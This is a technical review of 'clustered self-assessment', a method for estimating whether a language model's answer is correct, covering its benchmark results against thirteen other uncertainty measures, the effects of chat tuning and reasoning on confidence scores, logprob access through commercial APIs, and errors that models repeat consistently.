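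Cao and colleagues attribute most of the computation to generating the samples and describe the NLI model as lightweight. Kuhn and colleagues likewise found that comparing a pair of answers took much less time than generating one token with their main model, which had up to 30 billion parameters. Hoche and colleagues, by contrast, say pairwise comparison takes a prohibitive amount of computation at scale, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Their encoder runs only once per answer, so nine answers need nine runs instead of as many as 72.

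With a large language model and eight samples or fewer, the comparisons are unlikely to add much to the total computation. They make up a larger share when the model is small and its answers are only a few tokens long, because generating the answers then takes little computation too. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Members of the same Tokyo group have also looked for less computationally demanding methods. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports results comparable to those of existing measures with substantially less computation.

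## Results against other measures in the original experiments

Clustered self-assessment needs several calls to the model for each answer, so it is only worth using if it outperforms scores that need less computation. Cao and colleagues compared it with thirteen existing measures in a paper published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

### Questions, models and grading

The tests covered 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, 3,610 from Natural Questions and 11,334 news articles from XSum, each of which the models had to summarise in one sentence. The tests were run on seven open models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 14 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion.

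OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each greedy answer was correct, replying "True" or "False" based on the question and the dataset's reference answers. Its instructions were to count a partly correct answer as false. Cao and colleagues preferred this to older checks, such as measuring how many words an answer shares with the reference, because reference lists are incomplete and any cut-off for word overlap is arbitrary. Errors in such checks can also favour particular measures. For instance, if a check wrongly marks long answers as incorrect, a measure that gives long answers low scores will look better than it is.

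GPT-4.1 makes mistakes too, and the paper doesn't report how often its judgments agree with people's. The summarization results call for particular caution because the printed grading prompt labels both the reference summary and the model's summary "Reference Summary". This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used that wording, the labels didn't identify which summary GPT-4.1 should grade.

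### The thirteen rivals

Four of the rivals need no extra samples. Probability is simply the model's probability for the whole greedy answer. Perplexity corrects this for length:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer only 0.35, but both have a perplexity of 1.11. A third measure, tokenSAR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer's meaning. The fourth is the simplest form of P(True), in which the model is given only one answer.

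The other nine use sampled answers. Predictive entropy measures the spread over exact wordings, and LN-entropy does the same but corrects for length. The sentenceSAR measure treats a sample as more probable when other samples resemble it, and SAR combines this with tokenSAR. EigenScore measures the spread of the samples' hidden states. The remaining four are semantic entropy and three network measures (Deg, EigV and Ecc) from Lin and colleagues.

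### How well the scores rank answers

The table gives AUROCs for two models. Every measure that uses further samples is given eight. The table omits six competing measures, none of which ranks second in any column.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-32B, XSum | Gemma-3-12B, TriviaQA | Gemma-3-12B, Natural Questions | Gemma-3-12B, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
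| Clustered self-assessment | 0.940 | 0.850 | 0.797 | 0.930 | 0.843 | 0.728 |
| P(True) | 0.890 | 0.785 | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.609 | 0.562 |
| Probability | 0.883 | 0.763 | 0.493 | 0.878 | 0.729 | 0.624 |
| Perplexity | 0.879 | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.895 | 0.745 | 0.648 |
| SAR | 0.882 | 0.769 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.724 | 0.596 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.697 | 0.851 | 0.726 | 0.564 |
| EigV | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.706 | 0.889 | 0.753 | 0.588 |
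| Deg | 0.848 | 0.777 | 0.648 | 0.902 | 0.805 | 0.591 |

Clustered self-assessment had the highest AUROC in all 21 combinations of model and task. It beat the next-best measure by 0.021 to 0.054 on the two question sets and by 0.053 to 0.110 on the summaries. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, the lead was 0.050, which means that a wrong answer outscored a correct one in 6% of pairs rather than 11%.

The paper gives no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain the differences between measures. With 3,610 questions, about half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of roughly 0.006. The difference between two measures should vary less than it would if they were tested on separate sets of answers, because both score the same answers.

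The best alternative to clustered self-assessment varies by model. On TriviaQA, six different measures come second across the seven models. P(True) is second for Qwen2.5-32B, with an AUROC of 0.890, but is the weakest of the thirteen measures for Gemma-3-12B, at 0.737. Clustered self-assessment scores 0.940 and 0.930 for the same two models. This consistency may matter more than its lead over the best alternative to a developer who has to choose a measure before testing, because the best alternative is known only after testing.

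### Two samples against sixteen

For Qwen2.5-32B, clustered self-assessment with only two further samples scores 0.933 on TriviaQA and 0.840 on Natural Questions. With sixteen samples, semantic entropy scores 0.871 and 0.812, and EigV scores 0.877 and 0.818. In the paper's tables, clustered self-assessment with two samples outperforms all thirteen other measures with sixteen, for every model and on both question sets. This is a stronger result than the paper's own statement that some of the other measures need up to sixteen samples to be competitive. Clustered self-assessment with two samples also takes four calls to the language model, compared with seventeen for semantic entropy with sixteen samples.

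More samples don't always improve the other measures. For Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of SAR falls from 0.914 with two samples to 0.889 with eight and 0.874 with sixteen, a decline that Cao and colleagues don't explain. With two samples each, clustered self-assessment leads SAR by only 0.008, the smallest lead in the results. Comparing all measures at eight samples therefore understates how well SAR can do on this model.

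The sampling temperature might also have put some of the other measures at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues varied it only for their own method and kept it at 0.5 for the others. That setting is reasonable for semantic entropy, since Kuhn and colleagues got their best results with it, but the remaining measures may work best at different temperatures.

### Brier scores

Cao and colleagues also test calibration by reporting Brier scores, where lower is better, for their method and three others. One is normalized semantic entropy, which is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

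| Measure | Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | Gemma-3-27B, TriviaQA | Gemma-3-27B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.084 | 0.160 | 0.072 | 0.174 |
| P(True) | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.235 |
| Normalized semantic entropy | 0.120 | 0.199 | 0.094 | 0.246 |
| Probability | 0.227 | 0.316 | 0.198 | 0.350 |

Clustered self-assessment again ranks first for all seven models on both question sets, but the measures it is compared with are weak. Always giving a score of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25, however many answers are right. On Natural Questions, the probability measure does worse than that for six of the seven models. It is the probability of one exact wording and wasn't designed to estimate whether the answer is true.

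Rescaled entropy isn't an estimate of that kind either. The paper doesn't print the formula, but its description suggests dividing the entropy by the highest value possible for the number of clusters K:

confidence = 1 − SE / ln K

The three clusters in the Eiffel Tower example have an entropy of 1.01 nats, and ln 3 is 1.10, so the confidence is 0.08, although half the samples give Paris. If eight of nine answers agree, the confidence is only 0.50. Two clusters of equal size always give 0, even if the greedy answer is right half the time. Self-consistency would give 0.50, 0.89 and 0.50 in these three cases. It would have been a more demanding comparison, because it uses the same samples and is already a share between 0 and 1.

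Cao and colleagues also don't report the models' accuracies, which makes the Brier scores hard to interpret. If Qwen2.5-32B answers 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.7 would give a Brier score of 0.21, and the method's 0.084 is 60% lower. If it answers 90% correctly, a constant confidence of 0.9 would give 0.09, and 0.084 is about 7% lower. They could easily have reported the accuracies, because GPT-4.1 had already graded every answer.

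Comparing methods on the same model is safer than comparing scores between models, because the methods all score the same answers. On TriviaQA, for example, Gemma-3-27B has the best Brier score of the seven models, at 0.072, but the lowest AUROC, at 0.924, most likely because it answers more of the questions correctly.

The paper calls its scores "well calibrated" based only on Brier scores, which also reward ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It doesn't report expected calibration error (ECE) or the share of correct answers at each level of confidence, either of which would test the claim more directly.

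A measure can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA and found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.858 but a Brier score of 0.485, much worse than the 0.25 from a constant prediction of 0.5. Verbalized confidence had a lower AUROC, 0.731, but a better Brier score, 0.246.

Cao and colleagues used the raw probabilities and suggest that rescaling them on checked answers could improve them further. Rescaling would probably help the other measures more, since their raw scores are less well calibrated. The method's lead in Brier score would then shrink, though some of it should remain because the method also ranks answers better.

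### Predicting the score without sampling

A model's hidden states may already contain much of the information that sampling reveals. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract such information. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they stored the hidden state from one layer as the model finished its greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed their semantic entropy. They used a cut-off to divide the questions into high and low entropy, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe can be applied to a greedy answer without sampling any others.

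One experiment suggests that the probe detects uncertainty rather than some accidental feature of the questions. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage from which it could work out the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though it had not been trained with such passages.

A probe can also be trained directly on whether answers are correct. On the kinds of question used in training, this probe and the entropy probe detected errors about equally well. On a new set of questions, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.022 to 0.105, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas a probe trained on correctness may learn quirks of one dataset, such as which topics the model knows well.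 Neither probe matched methods that draw ten samples for each question.

Cao and colleagues trained probes on their own score using 70% of the TriviaQA questions, then tested them on the remaining 30% and on Natural Questions, which the probes had not seen. One version learned to predict only whether the score was above 0.5, and the other the score itself. Kossen and colleagues had preferred a high-or-low label for entropy, but a confidence score is already between 0 and 1, so a classifier that outputs probabilities can learn it directly.

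For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe trained on the full score had about the same Brier score on TriviaQA as the probe trained on correctness. On Natural Questions, its Brier score was substantially better than the correctness probe's, and also better than the semantic entropy probe's. Cao and colleagues conclude that their score is closer to the model's internal representation of uncertainty than semantic entropy is. However, the Brier score puts the entropy probe at a disadvantage, because that probe predicts the chance that entropy is high, which may not equal the chance that the answer is wrong.

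The test on new questions was also fairly undemanding, since both datasets consist of short factual questions. Kossen and colleagues used a wider range that included biomedical questions. Still, the approach could save a great deal of computation. Labelling the training questions with sixteen samples each takes about 125,000 calls to the language model, but this is done only once and requires no correct answers. Scoring an answer then takes no further calls. A developer would have to repeat the training for each new model.

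### Missing comparisons

Of the measures left out of the experiments, a stronger form of P(True) would have been the most informative comparison. Kadavath and colleagues got their best Brier scores in every case when the prompt had twenty worked examples and showed the model other sampled answers. Kossen and colleagues used a similar prompt for their P(True) baseline, in which each example gave a question, an answer, several samples and whether the answer was right. Cao and colleagues' P(True) prompt included neither the examples nor the samples, so their results can't show whether the model benefits from choosing among its answers or merely from seeing them.

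The paper also doesn't cite or test the scores that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2023. One of them, a low probability for "None of the above", would have needed no extra computation, because the program could read it from the same multiple-choice prompt. Ren and colleagues also used the options to pick a better answer. On TruthfulQA, PaLM-2 was right 58% of the time when they chose the most probable option, and 48% when they chose the sample with the most probable text. Cao and colleagues always keep the greedy answer, so their experiments don't show whether clustering would increase that gain.

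The experiments also omit BSDetector and the method from *Think Twice Before Trusting*, the two methods the paper names as closest to its own. They leave out verbalized confidence, which the paper dismisses as overconfident, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method of comparing an answer with invented alternatives. Omitting BSDetector and verbalized confidence probably made little difference on TriviaQA. With Qwen3-4B, Ou and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.760 for BSDetector and 0.731 for verbalized confidence, well below the 0.858 for P(True).

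Semantic token clustering, which Cao and colleagues from the same Tokyo group published earlier in 2026, is a more serious rival. It needs only the greedy answer. At each step it adds together the probabilities of tokens that mean the same, such as "TV" and "television", then multiplies the totals. The table compares its published AUROCs with those of clustered self-assessment with eight samples and those of the best of the thirteen rival measures.

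| Model and questions | Best of the thirteen rivals | Semantic token clustering | Clustered self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.900 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Natural Questions | 0.793 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The figures come from two papers, but the experiments seem similar enough to compare because both use the same numbers of questions and their AUROCs for plain probability differ by at most 0.006 on these models. Semantic token clustering does better than all thirteen rival measures in each row without drawing any extra samples. Clustered self-assessment still scores 0.019 to 0.039 higher, but a developer would have to weigh that gain against at least three more calls per answer.

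The other sampling-based measures could also be stronger. When Hoche and colleagues used their trained encoder to compare answers in place of the usual methods, the best resulting measure had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing one. That gain is larger than clustered self-assessment's lead on either question set, though it comes from different models and datasets. A better encoder might also improve clustered self-assessment, but probably by less, since its results barely changed with larger NLI models.

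No independent replication seems to have appeared. Ou and colleagues compared 21 measures on five models but did not include clustered self-assessment. Deg and EigV performed best on average across seven ways of judging a measure when models answered without writing out their reasoning, but the ranking could differ greatly between models. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-1B, Deg had an AUROC of 0.814 and the answer's probability had 0.618. With Qwen3-4B, Deg had 0.757 and the answer's probability had 0.847. A measure's lead on Qwen and Gemma models may therefore not carry over to another family.

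The lack of harder questions is a bigger gap. TriviaQA and Natural Questions date from 2017 and 2019, and they can be fairly easy for models that still get many SimpleQA questions wrong. On SimpleQA, Matta and colleagues found that P(True) performed far worse than self-consistency. Like P(True), clustered self-assessment depends on the model's judgment of its own answers, so its advantage over counting agreement could shrink or even reverse on harder questions. The largest model in the experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the results don't show whether the method would detect the errors that a frontier model still makes in late 2026.

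## Chat-tuned models and models that hide their probabilities

Most people use chat-tuned models, usually through a company's website or programming interface. Cao and colleagues' method needs logits, which many companies don't share. They tested base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 "to ensure comparability", which suggests that the three Qwen2.5 models were base models too, although they don't specify the versions. If so, none of their results comes from a chat-tuned model.

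### What chat tuning does to option probabilities

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat-tuned versions of six open models. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and the researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. Clustered self-assessment gets its score the same way. Each chat-tuned model took the test twice, once with the plain prompt given to the base models and once in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's replies. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

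| Model | Base | Chat-tuned, plain prompt | Chat-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, chat tuning adds 0.131 to the error and raises accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points. The chat format adds another 0.027 to the error and raises accuracy by only 1.1 points. Most of the added error comes from the tuning, so a developer can't remove much of it by going back to a plain prompt.

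Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say these errors cover all four options. However, they report a Brier score of 0.416 for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B. With its accuracy of 58%, that model couldn't have scored above about 0.35 if all four options counted. The figures therefore probably cover only the option each model chose. If so, the chat-tuned Gemma 3 27B gave its choice a probability close to 1 almost every time, although it was right on only 74.5% of the questions.

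*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found a similar change in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the original experiments. Chat tuning left its MMLU accuracy at about 72% but raised its ECE from 0.044 to 0.213. The ECE of verbalized confidence fell with chat tuning in six of nine combinations of model and question set, but verbalized confidence was never better calibrated than the chat-tuned models' answer probabilities.

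A model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still rank answers well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and read the option probabilities of four chat-tuned models. They then looked for the softmax temperature that would best calibrate each model, which is about 1 for a model that is already well calibrated.

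| Model | Accuracy | Temperature needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 4.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 4.9 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 5.1 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 29.3 | 0.83 |

If a model gives one option a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other three, a temperature of 4.1 lowers the 0.99 to 0.57. The raw probabilities were therefore far too extreme, but they still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Gemma may be an exception, since another analysis in the same paper gives it an AUROC of only 0.62.

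A developer with enough checked answers could rescale the scores of clustered self-assessment in the same way. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions to do this, but their wrong options were probably easier to reject than a model's own wrong answers. For example, a question about who won an engineering award had "Golden Gate" as an option.

Chat tuning may also change how a model uses "None of the above". In a second test, Kumaran and colleagues added a fifth option and told the models to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. Every list contained the right answer, yet Gemma chose the fifth option on 27% of the questions and DeepSeek on 82%. The prompt told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so a neutral prompt would probably produce lower rates. By contrast, the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 chose "none of the above" too rarely. If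 a chat-tuned model chooses it too often, correct answers will get low scores.

Chat tuning may also shorten the list of options. Proskurina and colleagues had each model write five explanations for its chosen answer, and the explanations resembled each other more after chat tuning in all nine combinations. If short answers become equally repetitive, all the samples will agree on more questions, leaving only the greedy answer and "None of the above" on the list.

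A smaller problem is that chat-tuned models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", which takes probability away from the letters and lowers every score. Starting the model's reply with "Answer:", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, should reduce this.

### Answers in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the model a question with one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. In one version the answer was part of the user's message, and in the other it was the model's own earlier reply.

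Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, an effect they call "ownership bias". The difference ranged from 7.0 points for Qwen3 30B to 31.2 for Gemma 3 4B, and was 7.6 for GPT-5.2, the one closed model they tested. When the models chose a phrase such as "somewhat high" instead, the average difference for the six open models was 26.8 points. They attribute the bias to a model treating having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to.

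Sycophancy, the tendency of chat-tuned models to agree with users, would lead to the opposite result. The bias also worsened calibration, raising the ECE of P(True) by 0.098 on average. The researchers don't report AUROC, so the effect on ranking is unclear.

On MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, including those it would not have chosen, so that part of the experiment shows the effect of where an answer appears rather than who wrote it. But the bias also appeared with open questions, with P(True) 7.5 points higher on a version of MMLU without options and 19.5 points higher on math word problems.

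As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. Clustered self-assessment does something similar, because its multiple-choice question lists the greedy answer among others without identifying it as the model's. It should therefore avoid most of the ownership bias as long as the developer asks the question in a new conversation, though no published experiment seems to have tested this.

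A list also keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about the four options one at a time. When the answers were in the model's own turn, its confidences added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on how the question was asked. When the answers were in the user's turn, the total was still at least 135%.

However, a neutral list doesn't remove the overconfidence that comes from chat tuning itself. The first MMLU experiment used a neutral list, with no answer presented as the model's own, and ECE still rose for all six models.

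### When a model reasons before choosing

Cao and colleagues' prompt makes the model choose a letter immediately. Many current models instead write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the letter then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. To get the probability for the question alone, a developer would have to average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

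P(A | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(A | question, r)

Here r is one possible chain of reasoning. Suppose a model chooses option A in 70% of its attempts and option B in the other 30%. The letter A might have a probability of 0.99 after reasoning that ends with "so the answer must be A", and 0.01 after reasoning that favours B. A single attempt therefore gives a score of 0.99 or 0.01, although the average is about 0.70. The score mostly shows which conclusion the model reached this time, and gives little information about how easily it could have reached another.

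In Kumaran and colleagues' test, DeepSeek often wrote at length despite instructions to reply with a single number, so some of its probabilities may have come after it had argued for an answer. This may partly explain why it needed a temperature of 29.3.

Asking a reasoning model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a large set of mathematics questions and drew ten responses to each. Most of the stated confidences fell on a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. The pattern was the same for wrong answers. Further training can improve the stated confidences, but a user of a finished model has to work with them as they are.

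A developer can also turn the reasoning off for the second round, if the model allows it. The letter's probability then has its original meaning, but the model judges the answer without the reasoning that may have produced it. Losing that reasoning probably matters little for simple facts, since Davidson and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't noticeably improve models' judgments of factual answers overall. It would matter more for a calculation that the model can't do in one step.

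### Which companies return token probabilities

Programming interfaces usually provide token probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. Requests for logprobs from OpenAI's original GPT-5 models fail with the message that they "are not supported with reasoning models". In March 2026, developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token the model produced, at least with reasoning turned off. Requests for the probabilities of several alternative tokens worked with GPT-5.1 but often caused errors with the later models.

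If the model picks the greedy answer's letter, the probability of the produced token is enough to score that answer. If it picks another letter with a probability of 0.7, the developer knows only that the greedy answer's score is at most 0.3, which is still enough to reject the answer in many applications.

According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still returns probabilities only when reasoning is off, its most capable models can't provide the score.

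Google used to return log probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini but stopped with newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature that July in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, as a way to build more reliable applications, and it worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs. The reply was that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The thread is older than Gemini 4, so Google may have changed its policy since. Anthropic's interface for Claude has traditionally returned only text.

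Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Some companies that host these models also provide the probabilities, and Kumaran and colleagues got those of DeepSeek and Qwen 80B from Together.ai. For now, clustered self-assessment as published can be used mainly with open-weight models and some older closed ones.

### Counting choices instead

Without token probabilities, a developer can ask the multiple-choice question many times with random sampling and use the share of replies that choose the greedy answer. This estimates the probability that the method would otherwise read directly. If the true probability is p, the standard error with N repetitions is

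√(p(1 − p)/N)

When p is 0.8, ten repetitions give a standard error of about 0.13, and reducing that to 0.02 takes 400 repetitions. Counting also produces ties, as self-consistency does. An option with a probability of 0.95 would be chosen in all ten repetitions about 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.99 about 90% of the time, so both would often score 1. Since chat-tuned models have such extreme probabilities, most answers could tie at a score of 1.

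Each repetition produces only a letter, but the model has to process the whole question again. With eight further samples, twenty repetitions raise the number of calls from 10 to 29. Repetitions take much more computation if the model writes a chain of reasoning each time, but counting the chosen letters then averages over different chains, which a single letter's probability can't do. The developer can also shuffle the options between repetitions to reduce the effect of any preference the model has for the first one.

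The counts depend on the temperature, which the developer can't always set. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had to use the default for Claude Sonnet 5 because its interface rejected any other setting. They used 99 TriviaQA questions to compare confidence scores that need only the model's text. They didn't test repeated multiple-choice questions, but one of their scores was the share of three further answers that agreed with the first.

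| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being correct, stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst, partly because many answers got the same score with only three samples. The stated confidences did far better than those of the small open models in earlier experiments. But the two models made only nine and eight errors, so these AUROCs are imprecise. Rewording the request for a probability moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

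These results suggest an alternative to counting that takes only one call. The developer could show the model the clustered options, including "None of the above", and ask it to write a probability for each. The model would still be comparing the candidates with one another. The probabilities might still fall on a few high values, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a developer would need to test the method on checked answers before relying on it.

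## Errors the model repeats every time

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia three times and it answers "Sydney" each time. Semantic entropy is 0 and self-consistency is 1, so both measures give the wrong answer their highest confidence. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the usual uncertainty measures all share this weakness. Chen and colleagues used the Sydney example in their conference slides.

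### The clustering argument

Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without correct labels to learn from. An analyst can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but tight groups may still correspond to nothing real. Chen and colleagues apply this to language models in four steps:

1. The usual uncertainty measures are forms of clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters openly. EigV estimates the number of clusters from eigenvalues, as an algorithm called spectral clustering does. P(True) sorts answers into regions of high and low confidence inside the model.
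2. Clustering shows only how well a model's outputs agree with one another, because nothing in the calculation refers to the facts.
3. Models give some false answers consistently.
4. The measures therefore assign high confidence to these answers, which are the most dangerous errors because users have the least reason to check them.

By their formulas, semantic entropy and self-consistency return their most confident score whenever all the samples agree, even if they are all wrong. This is true whether or not the methods are called clustering. Chen and colleagues also extend this criticism to any score computed without outside facts, including some that they don't class as clustering.

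The argument shows that such scores can't guarantee that an answer is true. They can still carry information about truth, and AUROCs of 0.8 or more on trivia questions suggest that they carry a good deal. Farquhar and colleagues accepted the lack of a guarantee in their work on semantic entropy. They aimed to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, not errors a model makes consistently.

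### Objections and replies

Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score meant to protect users has to separate right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge uncertainty measures this way, because they compute AUROC from whether answers are correct. They are answering the objection that uncertainty concerns a model's beliefs rather than the truth. On that view, if bad training data have led a model to answer consistently that Sydney is Australia's capital, a good measure should report high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful in research.

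The reply seems right for a user deciding whether to check an answer, but it conflicts with another of their claims, that current evaluations reward self-consistency. AUROC rewards agreement only when the answers that agree are correct. The reply also doesn't make the task possible, because no calculation on a model's outputs and internal states can reveal the error if they show no trace of doubt about Sydney.

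Chen and colleagues argue that agreement among a model's answers stops being informative when the model is consistently wrong. In their view, agreement still gets high AUROCs because easy cases dominate those averages. They propose testing uncertainty measures as alarms, by allowing false alarms on fewer than, say, 0.1% of correct answers and counting the share of wrong answers caught.

This test is demanding, but it flags only answers that score below nearly all the correct ones, and repeated errors tend to score high. The errors it catches are therefore mostly the easy ones. The error rate among the highest-scoring answers would show more directly how many repeated errors go undetected.

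Some researchers expect larger models to solve the problem, since Kadavath and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated. Chen and colleagues reply that chat tuning pushes probabilities away from true frequencies, which fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues also argue that larger models may simply become more persuasive when they are wrong.

Engineers may object that a measure's sensitivity to temperature is a useful way to adjust it. Chen and colleagues reply that choosing a threshold is a legitimate adjustment, but that a score that changes a lot with temperature is unreliable. Clustered self-assessment does fairly well here, as its AUROC varied by at most 0.017 across temperatures. The last objection is that open-ended writing has no single correct answer. They reply that the facts in it often do, since a treatment plan can be worded in many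 ways but the dose it gives is either safe or toxic.

### Is P(True) a form of clustering?

P(True) doesn't compare several answers, so the claim that it is clustering needs separate evidence. Chen and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reduced to two dimensions, as it judged answers to QASC, a set of school science questions. Answers with a high P(True) formed a dense group apart from those with a low P(True). They conclude that the model is calculating how far an answer lies from the centre of its own confidence, rather than judging whether the answer is correct.

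The plot can't support that conclusion. A model computes the logits for "True" and "False" from its final hidden state h, by multiplying h by a fixed list of weights for each token:

ln [P(True) / P(False)] = (w_True − w_False) · h

Answers with very different ratios must therefore have different final hidden states. The same would apply to a score that was always right, and to the classifiers trained on correct labels that Chen and colleagues recommend. Colouring the points by whether each answer was correct would have been more informative. If the two groups had largely matched the correct and incorrect answers, the plot would have been evidence that P(True) tracks correctness on those questions.

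Chen and colleagues acknowledge that P(True) works differently from the measures that compare samples. P(True) could still fail on repeated errors, because whatever makes a model keep producing a wrong answer may also make it judge that answer true. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

### How often models repeat errors

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each SQuAD question ten times, all ten answers were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share would probably be higher if it also counted wrong answers that differed only in wording.

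Researchers don't agree on a name for these errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls them "stubborn hallucinations". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur however the question is phrased, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary from sample to sample.

A model can also be confidently wrong about a question it answers correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected TriviaQA and Natural Questions items that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They put a short preamble before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and looked for wrong answers under greedy decoding. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the next most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each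 measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold for certainty. Chat tuning made this worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat-tuned version's had one of at least 0.9. With a second preamble, about two students taking a test, the same questions produced confident errors again more often than chance would predict, for every model and measure.

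These errors differ from the Sydney example because the model answers the plain question correctly. Rewording the question would expose many of them. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors that the model gives as its settled answer, so their results support only part of the clustering argument.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts the errors a model makes with more confidence than its average for correct answers. These include errors the model repeats every time. With self-consistency as the confidence score, such high-confidence errors made up 17% to 53% of the errors on TriviaQA, depending on the model. With P(True), they made up 35% to 78%. These figures may overstate the problem, because even a score unrelated to correctness would put roughly half the errors above the threshold, and more if most scores were close to 1.

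Larger models made fewer errors, but not always fewer errors that they repeated consistently. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 28.8% of the TriviaQA questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 17.4%, but errors above the self-consistency threshold rose from 5.8% of all answers for the 8B model to 9.2% for the 70B model. For Qwen2.5, they fell from 12.8% with the 7B model to 10.4% with the 72B model.

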